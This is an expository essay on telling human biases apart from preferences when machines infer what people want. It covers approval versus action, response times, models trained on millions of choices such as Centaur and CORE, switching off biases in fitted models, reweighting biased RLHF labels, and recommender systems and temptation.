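In games between people, the reward is harder to set, because a player who gives up points may have reasoned badly or may care what the other player gets. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. Their neural network predicted the decisions better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour did, but better prediction doesn't by itself show which explanation is right.

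Experimenters can also leave the reward unknown and randomly change something that should not affect the choice, such as the social security digits that influenced the students' offers. Another such change is adding an option that nobody should want. In one consumer study, an inferior third option shifted people's choices towards quality and away from price. Binz and Schulz (2026) tried to reproduce this effect, among others, in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*.

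Suppose 40% of shoppers choose the better of two pairs of headphones, and that share rises to 55% when the shop adds a third pair that is clearly worse. If the shop assigned shoppers to the two displays at random, both groups have the same tastes on average, so the third pair must have caused the difference. We can call the difference a bias if we assume that an option people reject should not affect their choice between the others. Even then, we don't know which group chose what it wanted. The first two pairs may have been hard to compare without the third, in which case the shoppers who saw only two pairs made the biased choices.

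### What people do and what they approve of

In a comment on Armstrong's essay *Learning human preferences*, Sammy Martin proposes a way around this. People sometimes do one thing and approve of another. If their wants and beliefs are the same in both cases, Martin argues, any difference between what they do and what they approve of must be bias. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences. Racial bias also tends to differ between the two.

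Suppose we ask the student to approve or reject plans for other papers of the same kind, and they approve of waiting for 27% of them. That is log-odds of −1, compared with +1 for what they do. If $L$ is the same in both cases, it cancels out when we subtract:

$$(L - 10g_{\text{act}}) - (L - 10g_{\text{approve}}) = 2$$

The student therefore acts as if starting now helps 20 percentage points less than they assume when approving plans. (Martin would call this a difference in how the student selects an answer rather than in what they believe, but the arithmetic is the same.) We now know that at least one of these two estimates is biased, even though we don't know how much the student values the free weeks.

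To find $L$, we still need to know how accurate the approval is. If we assume it is free of bias, so that $g_{\text{approve}} = 0.5$, we get $L = 4$. This is too high for the overconfident student, whose true value is 2, because that student is still somewhat overconfident when approving. An observer who took the actions at face value would have inferred 6, so using approval halves the error.

A student who was equally overconfident in both cases would give the same answers twice, and the second set would make the observer's estimate more precise but no less biased. Being asked may also change what a student wants. A student might approve of an early start because it sounds responsible, and the observer would then mistake the wish to make a good impression for a correction.

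Martin suggested training one system on people's actions and another on their approval, then checking whether the two behave differently, but did not test this. Martin still expected to need some examples labelled as biases, though perhaps fewer. How people express approval might also be open to influence. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports human studies of whether people can be led to express preferences that fit the model a developer has assumed. Where this works, it makes the inference more accurate only if people's answers also move closer to what they want.

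### Response times, gaze and questionnaires

The diner who has noodles every night may prefer them strongly or only slightly, and the orders alone can't tell us which, but the time the diner takes to decide might. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when their responses are harder to predict, and responses are hardest to predict when the options are close in value.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tested this with Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. They measured how well Centaur's uncertainty about each choice explained nearly four million response times. The fit accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with 77% using the uncertainty of specialised cognitive models and 75% using that of the language model before this training. These percentages include variance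 from other sources, such as some people being slower than others, so the differences between the figures are more informative than the figures themselves.

Response times measure how close two options seem to a person, and a bias can change how close they seem. The overconfident student compares 11 points with 10. A student with accurate beliefs who values the free weeks at 6 compares 10 with 9, and should take just as long because the gap is also one point. Response times therefore won't show which student is making a mistake. Using them also assumes that people are slow because the options are close, when they may just find the arithmetic hard.

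Gaze is evidence about an earlier step, when a person takes in the information they use to decide. Banerjee and colleagues had to add up the probabilities of everything a driver might have had in mind. A camera that showed the driver never looking at the ice would rule out many of those possibilities. To use gaze this way, we have to assume that people take account of what they look at and ignore the rest. This is only roughly true, since a driver can look straight at ice while thinking about something else. We must also decide which omissions are errors, because it is sensible to ignore some things, such as a parked car that is out of the way.

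Questionnaires about people's habits, moods and wants count as evidence if people know themselves fairly well and answer honestly. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled Psych-201, a collection of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. They gave language models what they knew about a participant, including age, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers, before asking the models to predict that person's responses. This information made practically no difference to accuracy, changing it by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations.

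The details didn't help even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour. So the result is probably stronger evidence that these models use such details poorly than that the details contain little information.

### Labelled examples

A researcher can also tell a machine directly that certain cases are biases and others are preferences. No one could list all of a person's biases and preferences, but in Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few general labels, such as "people often overlook options they have never seen", are enough for the machine to start reading psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels as information about people.

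In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for this to work, because interpreting the text requires the categories the machine is trying to learn. Armstrong's example is a saying attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Before inferring human preferences from this, a sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what wars Herodotus knew and how much people's values have changed since. The reader would answer these questions using a prior understanding of what people want and how they go wrong.

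People have this understanding partly because they can imagine themselves in someone else's place. To copy the part of the brain that does this, we would first have to find it. If it is mixed up with the rest of the brain, we would already need to understand people to recognise it.

Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of a human brain would help. The answer depends on which of three levels of access an observer has:

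- *Black-box* access shows only behaviour, meaning what the person does in each situation.
- *White-box* access also shows the mechanism, meaning which parts there are and how they affect one another.
- *Structured white-box* access shows the mechanism with its parts labelled, so that the observer knows which of them hold beliefs and which hold preferences.

A perfect brain scan would give white-box access, but someone would still have to add the labels, as with Alice's poker program. Preferring simple explanations works quite well for inferring a mechanism from behaviour, but poorly for deciding how to label its parts. The simplest labelling may put nearly the whole brain under one label and leave the others almost empty.

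Richer definitions exclude more of these labellings. For instance, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs. Someone who learns that the noodle shop has closed will immediately change their plans for where to eat, but will still like noodles. So a part of the brain that changes completely with each new fact probably doesn't hold preferences.

Knowing what people want also helps explain their behaviour. Someone who describes a hockey match without mentioning what the teams want has to explain separately why all the players start skating the other way after the interval. A machine that needs to predict people may well develop a concept like "goal" for the same reason. It is less clear that it would learn to distinguish goals from errors. We can know that a team wants to score without knowing whether a reckless pass was a misjudgement or showing off.

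Today's language models can explain why anchoring is a bias. The optimistic scenario predicts this, but the pessimistic scenario is also consistent with it, because anchoring is a familiar case. The scenarios differ about cases unlike any that people have labelled or discussed. A machine's answers to those cases are hard to score because people disagree about the right answers.

### Models trained on millions of choices

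Researchers can collect far more choices instead of adding new kinds of evidence. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, written out as text. Each transcript includes the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. To make Centaur, the researchers added a small number of parameters to Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained the added ones to predict the person's next choice.

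The usual score for such a model is its average negative log-likelihood. Converted into percentages, the scores give the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model assigned to the choice the person actually made:

| Test | Centaur | Specialised cognitive models | Llama without the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 57% | 56% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 54% | 53% |
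| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 38% | 54% |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 19% | none available | 15% |

Centaur predicted new people's behaviour better than the specialised models in all but one experiment, but it was less clear what it had learned. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's actual choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when given only the person's earlier choices. Since people tend to repeat or alternate their answers, a model can predict many of them by continuing the pattern.

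Oh and Gobet checked this across 27 experiments with smaller models trained on the same data. Removing the instructions reduced the models' gain over guessing by only 16%. But when they also replaced the details of what people saw and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "some points", predictions fell below chance. So on most tasks the models do rely on what happened in the experiment, although part of the fall may have come from the altered text being unlike anything in the training data. They also found that model size hardly matters for familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, but that larger models did better on new ones.

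In October 2026, Binz and Schulz published CORE, a much smaller successor to Centaur. It has several layers of memory, each storing the difference between its input and what the memory already predicted. They fitted it to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments, and it predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. Centaur was trained on an earlier, smaller collection, which may explain some of the gap.

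### Does accurate prediction identify a bias?

A model can predict people's choices well without capturing why they make them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain this with a choice between two slot machines, A and B. At first A pays out 80% of the time and B 20%, and after 50 rounds the two rates swap.

Suppose a player notices the swap after five rounds and changes to B for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the player's last 99 choices. It misses only the change to B, which is the choice that showed the player was learning. If the same model plays by itself, starting with A, it never changes and wins 50 times on average, while the player wins 77 times on average.

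When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, it adapted to the swap only weakly, and in some runs not at all. The untrained Llama adapted more, although it was worse at predicting a simulated learner's choices one at a time. In a second task, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people do in that task and earned a similar score. Both findings can be true because they describe different features of its play.

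CORE did better on this kind of test. Binz and Schulz simulated it in 47 experiments and checked whether its choices showed the effects reported in the original studies. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects, including 9 of 13 in choices about risk and delay. It failed to reproduce, among others, a framing effect in moral dilemmas and the effect of the inferior third option. Not all of these failures are due to flaws in the model. Six of the missed effects were in the right direction but not statistically significant, and some of these also disappear fairly often when one resamples the human data.

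Even a perfect score for CORE would not show where biases end and preferences begin. CORE has no reward function or any other representation of what a person wants, so it provides no standard for judging their choices. It can reproduce a tendency to take fewer risks, but someone has to judge separately whether that tendency is a mistake.

The two-step task, another standard experiment, shows how researchers supply this judgement. Each spaceship usually flies to one of two planets, and the player picks a ship and looks for treasure where it lands. Some players repeat a choice that just won treasure, others work out which ship is likeliest to reach the better planet, and many do a bit of both. Centaur reproduces this spread of strategies. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that the task has no objectively correct answers, and defines human error in it as reliance on the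 first, habit-like strategy. That is a reasonable standard, but a player who finds planning tiresome might reject it because the extra treasure isn't worth the effort to them.

If researchers choose a model by its overall fit to human responses, they can end up with one that is worse at predicting people's errors. *HumanDec* (2026) compared two ways of training models to predict how people classify images. Models trained on the correct answers generally fit the full set of human responses better, because people are usually right. But models trained on human answers were better at predicting which wrong answer someone would give.

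Other critics object to Centaur as an explanation of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) argues that predicting behaviour successfully is not enough to explain it, and that simple changes to an experiment make Centaur behave implausibly. Science (2025) reported complaints that it can recall too many digits and respond faster than any human. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) adds that a theory of the mind should rule some things out. No serious theory allows people to remember a long list better than a short one, but Centaur could learn to predict such people just as easily as real ones. In this respect it resembles the unrestricted planner of the impossibility theorem, which cannot explain behaviour because it can produce any behaviour at all.

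Oh and Gobet accept that models like Centaur don't explain how people choose, but suggest using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. If a theory of some bias predicts choices much worse than Centaur does, the theory has missed a pattern in the data. Kuperwajs and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2023 with 82.8 million moves in the four-in-a-row game, and found systematic failures in a planning model of the same general kind that Holton and colleagues fitted to their patients. The comparison shows where the smaller model is wrong, but people have to work out what to add to it.

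### Checking a fitted bias

Parameter recovery tests only whether a method works when its assumptions hold. To learn whether a fitted bias describes a real person, we need that person's behaviour on another day or in another task, or a separate measurement of the same trait.

The simplest of these is a retest. Suppose someone's choices give a discount rate of $k = 0.1$ per day on Monday and 0.5 on Friday. Under the hyperbolic formula, £100 in five days is worth £67 now at the first rate and £29 at the second. An assistant that used Monday's rate to correct Friday's choices would get them badly wrong. Parameters from laboratory tasks are often unstable from one session to the next and correlate only weakly with questionnaires, according to several reviews cited by Kim and colleagues, including one by Enkavi and colleagues (2019).

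Instability also weakens any correlation with other measures. If $r$ is the true correlation between two traits, and each measure's reliability is the correlation it would have with itself on a retest, then we can expect to observe

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

If a laboratory parameter has a reliability of 0.4 and a questionnaire 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 between what they measure would appear as 0.3. A weak correlation may therefore mean that the bias has little to do with the trait, or that the task measures the bias badly. More realistic tasks may help. According to Kim and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that performance in the highway game tracked people's self-reported impulsivity better than traditional laboratory measures did.

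However, a stable parameter could be a preference rather than a bias. A liking for noodles, for example, is also stable. Retesting shows that we have measured something lasting about the person, but not which of the two it is.

Predicting behaviour in a new task is a harder test, because a parameter that merely summarises someone's habits in one game should fail in another. Centaur's success with new stories and extra slot machines is evidence of this sort about people in general. The large collections Psych-101 and Psych-201 can't provide it for individuals because, as Oh and Gobet point out, each participant appears in only one experiment. They can't show, for example, whether a person who is short-sighted in one task is short-sighted in the next. Testing Shah and colleagues' assumption that a person plans alike in similar tasks requires data on the same person in several tasks.

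Kim and colleagues inferred planning depths for pedestrians and drivers, then compared them with questionnaire responses. One of their measures is how much a person's depth varies with the situation. Suppose there are only two depths, and a pedestrian spends half the time near cars. If the model gives the deeper one a weight of 10% near cars and 90% elsewhere, knowing the situation gives 0.53 bits of information about depth. If the weight is 50% everywhere, knowing the situation gives no information about depth.

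Among the 52 pedestrians, those with higher anxiety scores varied less (correlation −0.295, 95% confidence interval −0.53 to −0.02, $p = 0.033$). The effect is small, equivalent to about 9% of the variation in people's ranks. After controlling for task performance, the correlation fell to −0.225 and was no longer significant ($p = 0.108$). Kim and colleagues tested two hypotheses at the usual 5% level, and the anxiety result would not have passed the stricter 2.5% level that researchers often use for two tests.

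Their recovery tests give another reason for caution. The measure would produce this correlation even if anxious people adjusted to the situation no less than others and differed only in their overall mix of depths.

The other hypothesis linked motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, to how much a person's depth changes near a vehicle:

| Correlation with impulsivity | 52 pedestrians | 47 drivers |
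|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −0.175 ($p = 0.214$) | +0.290 ($p = 0.048$) |
| Controlling for task score | −0.245 ($p = 0.080$) | +0.423 ($p = 0.003$) |

The relationship between impulsivity and the change in planning depth has opposite signs in the two tasks. Kim and colleagues explain that pedestrians as a group planned less deeply near cars and drivers planned more deeply, so in both tasks the more impulsive people made a larger change in their group's usual direction. This explanation fits both results, but it would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the result of a third task. The pedestrian result could also easily be chance.

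The measure behind the driver result is noisy. Averaging three training runs, as Kim and colleagues did, raises its reliability only from about 0.2 to about 0.43. By the formula above, the true correlation would have to be about 0.65 to produce the observed 0.42, even if the questionnaire were perfectly reliable. A correlation that high between a driving game and a questionnaire would be surprising, so some of the 0.42 is probably luck.

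A larger study might confirm both correlations, and we could be more confident that the inferred depth reflects something lasting about a person. But anxious and impulsive people may also differ in what they want. Someone who scores high on anxiety may look just as far ahead as anyone else but care more about not being hit by a car.

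## Can an inferred bias be switched off in the model?

Once an observer has settled on a planner and a reward function for someone, they can calculate what that person would choose without the bias. They keep the reward function, replace the biased part of the planner with a neutral one, and recompute the choice.

For the overconfident student, the fitted values are $g = 0.1$ for how much starting now seems to help and $L = 2$ for the free weeks. The log-odds of waiting are $L - 10g = 1$, so the student waits for 73% of papers. The observer leaves $L$ alone and sets $g$ to its true value of 0.5. The log-odds become $2 - 5 = -3$, and the student in the model waits for only 5% of papers. This is an intervention, like shuffling the price tags, but it changes only the model, not the real student's behaviour.

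The answer is only as good as the fit. The student's record on ordinary papers fits every pair of values on the line $L = 1 + 10g$, and switching off the overconfidence gives a different result for each:

| Fitted $g$ | Fitted $L$ | Waits now | Waits with $g$ set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 73% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 73% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 73% | 73% |

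If the fit has put some of the bias into the reward function, switching the bias off in the model won't remove that portion, because the observer keeps the reward function.

The observer must also be able to change the biased part without changing anything else. A commuter might underestimate the trip to work by ten minutes but still arrive on time because they keep their watch ten minutes fast. An observer who corrects only this estimate will predict that the commuter arrives ten minutes early. That prediction is probably wrong if the commuter set the watch fast because they kept arriving late, since with a correct estimate they would have had no reason to set it fast.

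### What counts as neutral?

The student's case is easy in one respect, because the neutral value is the true odds, which are a matter of fact. Likewise, if a clinician thinks a test is right 80% of the time when it is actually right 70% of the time, the neutral value is 70%.

There is no such fact about discounting. To switch off the bias of the person who reversed their choice between $100 and $110, we have to say how they would treat a delay without it. Here are three candidates, with a third choice added for comparison:

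| | $100 now or $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 | $100 now or $110 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, with $k = 0.2$ | $100 | $110 | $100 |
| No discounting | $110 | $110 | $110 |
| Exponential, daily factor 0.99 | $110 | $110 | $100 |
| Exponential, daily factor 0.90 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An exponential discounter takes the $110 in both of the original choices if their daily discount factor is above about 0.909, and the $100 in both if it is below. Making the person consistent therefore means overruling one of their two choices. All three candidates remove the inconsistency, and the data don't favour any of them.

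Setting $k$ to zero is the simplest option, but it removes all of the person's impatience along with the inconsistency. Someone who doesn't discount at all would turn down $100 today for $101 in ten years.

A formula can make this decision easy to miss. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, the extra markdown on everything that is not immediate seems the obvious thing to delete, and deleting it leaves someone who takes the $110 both times in the earlier example. Deleting it means deciding that treating today as special is a mistake and that the steady daily discount is a taste. The hyperbolic formula can't be divided this way, because $k$ produces both the impatience and the reversals.

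With money, we can sometimes judge a choice by a standard that doesn't depend on the person's patience. Someone who can borrow at 20% a year could choose the $110, borrow $100 until tomorrow for about 5 cents, and have almost $10 left after repaying the loan. That is better than taking the $100, however impatient they are. The argument doesn't apply to people who can't borrow, or to choices about donuts.

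The same problem arises when the way a choice is presented affects what people choose. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of people who save more for retirement when the money comes out of future raises rather than present pay. An algorithm would infer that they want to save a lot if it were trained on the first arrangement, and little if it were trained on the second. We can't remove the effect by asking what they would save under a neutral arrangement, because the money has to come from somewhere and no source is neutral.

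Many researchers take a person's more considered decisions as the neutral standard. In a study of Facebook's algorithms, Agan and colleagues did so while accepting that nobody can know for certain what someone truly wants. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, they use "preferences" as shorthand for the decisions of system 2, the slow and deliberate one. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Pink prefer "reflective equilibrium", meaning what people would choose if they applied their most considered judgement to all the information available at the time. These standards can disagree, since someone can deliberate carefully without having looked at all the information. (Whether either standard gives anyone authority to overrule the person is a separate question.)

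### Screen time without temptation

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) inferred a bias from data on real people and then switched it off in their model. They define a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance, so their neutral standard is the choice a person makes ahead of time. In the $100 and $110 example, this would mean trusting the choice made a month before.

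They recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. A randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid this group to set limits, but 78% of them set limits that restricted their use and kept using those limits through the final weeks. Across the whole group, use fell by 22 minutes a day. Someone who always used their phone as much as they had planned would have had little reason to set such a limit.

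The researchers also offered randomly chosen participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, so part of people's use is habit.

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of temptation and habit to these results and then removed the temptation. Their main estimate assumes that the limits eliminated self-control problems completely. This is cautious, because if the limits removed only part of the problem, the full problem would be larger. Under this assumption, the direct effect is the 22 minutes. But using an app less today also weakens the habit tomorrow, so the model predicts a total fall of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The researchers changed only the temptation and let the habit respond through its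 own equation, because holding the habit fixed would have missed more than half of the effect.

The researchers calculated the 48-minute figure but could not check it, because no participant lived without temptation for long enough. The figure depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade, though most of the alternative assumptions they tried made it larger. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

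An average can also mislead anyone who acts on it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) attributes less than 10 minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An app that cut everybody's use by the average of 48 minutes would take away time that many people want to spend and still leave others with an hour they regret. The data are from 2020, before short videos became so popular, so the current figures may be quite different.

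### Giving biased judgements less weight

Developers who train language models on human judgements would need many such experiments to model every bias of every annotator. Horter and colleagues try a method that takes less work because it doesn't require a model of the bias. They give each comparison its own rationality parameter $\beta$ and lower it when the person's choice looks biased.

One of their examples is the Linda problem. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cares deeply about discrimination, and most then say she is more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The neutral standard in this example is the laws of probability.

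A second language model acts as a judge. It reads the question and the two answers, and estimates the probability $D$ that the answer the person chose reflects a bias. The parameter for that comparison is

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold at which $\beta$ falls to a half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. (This $k$ has nothing to do with discounting.) With the values used for the larger of two datasets, $\theta = 0.4$ and $k = 30$, the change is abrupt:

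| $D$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.953 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

The reward model then learns to make this loss small for each comparison:

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

Here the two $r$s are the rewards it gives to the chosen and rejected answers. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the loss is nearly the same whatever the rewards are, so the comparison has almost no influence.

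Suppose four people compare a sound answer with a biased one, and three prefer the biased one. If $\beta$ is 1 for all four, the best-fitting rewards put the biased answer ahead by 1.1 points. If the judge instead gives $D = 0.3$ for the sound choice and $D = 0.5$ for each biased one, the best fit puts the sound answer ahead by about 2.6 points, even though only one person chose it.

Lowering $\beta$ equally for all four people would not help, because three of the four would still have chosen the biased answer. The best fit would put that answer even further ahead, since the same majority among noisier people implies a stronger preference. Horter and colleagues found that training with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 failed about as badly as training with it fixed at 1. On their smaller dataset, they also tried scoring only whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, regardless of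 the person's answer. The resulting language model gave the sound answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% when the score depended on the person's answer.

For the main test, they used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, with two possible answers to each question and three biased labels for every sound one. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and tested that on 2,900 new questions:

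| Training of the language model | Sound answers |
|---|---|
| None on these labels | 42.4% |
| Ordinary, with $\beta = 1$ | 1.8% |
| With $\beta$ adjusted for each comparison | 67.6% |

This is a large improvement on ordinary training, but the adjusted model still failed to give the sound answer about a third of the time. Random guessing would score 50%. The model scored 82.7% when there were equal numbers of biased and sound labels, and 53.5% when there were five biased labels for each sound one.

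Horter and colleagues created these labels themselves rather than collecting them from people. They took questions with a known or least biased answer and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Real annotators make less regular mistakes, and developers often want their judgement on questions with no known answer. So the test shows that the method can work when most labels are biased in a known way, but not how well it would work on the labels that developers collect.

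The method also works only where the judge can recognise the bias. For the 21 biases on which the judge picked out the more biased answer more than 85% of the time, adjusting $\beta$ raised the score by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also had to label 20 examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was consistently wrong, then reverse its verdicts for those. The results depend on these labels, which are a small set of normative assumptions.

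Giving a biased judgement less weight is different from correcting it. If all four people fall for the bias, low weights leave the reward model with hardly any evidence about what they want. A correction could still recover some of that evidence, but only if we know how large the bias is. For example, if people choose the longer of two answers 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2. If we know from other tests that length alone adds 1.5, the remaining 0.5 must come from the content, so the longer answer is still slightly better.

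Search engines give a practical example of correcting a bias. People tend to click on results near the top of the page, even when a lower result would answer their question better. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe how researchers measured this *position bias* by tracking people's eyes, which led to better rankings. Suppose everyone looks at the first result and 10% click on it, while only 20% look at the fifth result and 6% of all users click on it. Among those who looked at each result, 10% clicked on the first and 30% on the fifth, so the fifth should move up. This correction has a clear neutral standard, which is what people would click if they looked at both results.

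### Recommending things to someone who gives in to temptation

A search engine can record where each result was on the page, but a recommender system has no record of which clicks people regret. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and has always dealt with this by buying only small bags. The pantry gradually replaces these with large bags, and the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to.

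Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work this out for someone watching a stream of videos. Like Peysakhovich, they divide the person into system 1 and system 2, and treat the wants of system 2 as the real ones. The model has four parameters:

- $v$ is the average value of a video to system 2 while it is still interested
- $W$ is the value of what the person could be doing instead
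- $q$ is the probability, after each video, that system 2 is still interested
- $p$ is the probability that a video hooks system 1, so that the person goes on to the next one without deciding to

System 2 stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ videos on average and gains $v - W$ from each. After that it would like to leave, but it has to wait for a video that doesn't hook system 1. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ videos on average, and each of them costs $W$. The expected length of a session and its value to system 2 are therefore

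$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the value would be negative, the person doesn't open the app. Here are some sessions with $v = 3$ and $W = 1$:

| Videos | $q$ | $p$ | Length | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
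| As hard to stop as the person will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that tried to please its users by making sessions longer would count the second and third rows as equally good. If we switch off system 1 in the model by setting $p$ to zero, the session in the second row stays at nine videos, but the one in the third row shrinks to five. The platform can't do this without knowing $p$, which it can't infer from session lengths alone. If it keeps making its videos harder to stop watching, sessions get longer until $p$ passes 0.91, when the person suddenly quits altogether.

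Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much they wanted to watch. In the third row, the person wanted five videos and watched nine. Setting the four extra videos equal to $p/(1-p)$ gives a $p$ of 0.8. This works if people can report accurately how much they wanted, which is an assumption about their biases.

Even a platform that knew $p$ might not want to choose videos with $p = 0$, because videos that are hard to stop watching are often more enjoyable too. If $v$ is $3 + p$ and $q$ is still 0.8, the session's value to system 2 is highest at about $p = 0.55$, where it is 11.5, compared with 10 at $p = 0$. A modeller can set $p$ to zero without changing $v$, but the platform can only choose among real videos, in which the two change together.

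### Removing the temptation from the goal but not from the prediction

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use ratings as well as choices to separate what people value from what tempts them. They call the value of an item its enrichment, $u$, and its immediate appeal its temptation, $t$. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but the model assumes that enrichment has more weight in ratings, because people reflect more when they rate something. With weights like those typical of the simulations, the scores are

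$$\text{choice} = 0.25u + 0.75t, \qquad \text{rating} = 0.75u + 0.25t.$$

Suppose a documentary has a choice score of 3.5 and a rating of 6.5. Solving the two equations gives an enrichment of $u = 8$ and a temptation of $t = 2$. A cat clip with a choice score of 6.5 and a rating of 3.5 has $u = 2$ and $t = 8$. Using the ratings alone would put enrichment at 6.5 for the documentary and 3.5 for the clip. These estimates are closer to the true values than the choice scores are, but temptation still affects them.

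It might seem that the platform should now recommend the documentary. But the person still has their bias, and may do something else instead. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. Suppose our viewer could be gambling online, which has a choice score of 5 and an enrichment of 1. The platform can recommend one item:

| Recommendation | $u$ | $t$ | Choice score | What the person does | Enrichment received |
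|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | Gambles | 1 |
| Cat clip | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | Watches the clip | 2 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | Watches the show | 6 |

The best recommendation is the popular science show. To find it, the platform has to ignore the temptation when it calculates what would be good for the viewer, but include it when it predicts what the viewer will do. A platform that removed the bias from both calculations would recommend the documentary, and the viewer would end up gambling.

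In simulations, the method beat rankings based on ratings or clicks alone, and it did so again in a test with real film ratings from the MovieLens website. MovieLens doesn't record which films people saw recommended and passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed for this test that temptation had no effect on the ratings. They simulated users' reactions to the new recommendations as well, so the test doesn't show that real viewers would be better off.

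Relying more on deliberate behaviour, such as ratings, reduces a bias without necessarily removing it. Agan and colleagues found that Facebook's news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, although users said they valued those posts just as much. The friend-suggestion tool, which people use more deliberately, did not show this pattern. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that the least automatic behaviour in the data does not generally reveal the unbiased preference. Suppose behaviour is scored from 0 (fully deliberate) to 1 (fully automatic), and a bias lowers a post's rank by 30% at 0.9 and by 22% at 0.5. A straight line through these points gives 12% at zero, but the bias there could be nearly 22% if the curve flattens below 0.5, or absent if the curve gets steeper. Without data below 0.5, the estimate depends on a psychological theory about the shape of the curve.

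Platforms could survey people about what they want, but surveys produce far less data than clicks. Staff from seven platforms discussed such alternatives at an 18-person workshop. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that these signals have a lot of unused potential but are hard to use on a large scale because the data is scarce and poor. Morewedge and colleagues recommend using stated preferences alongside behaviour rather than replacing it entirely, because people often can't explain why they prefer one thing to another.

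### Tests with real users

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely users were to engage with them, and it showed users more angry and hostile political tweets than the chronological feed did. Users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the hostile content, but may also have shown them more of their own side's views. If people's stated preferences include a bias towards their own side, this ranking keeps that bias.

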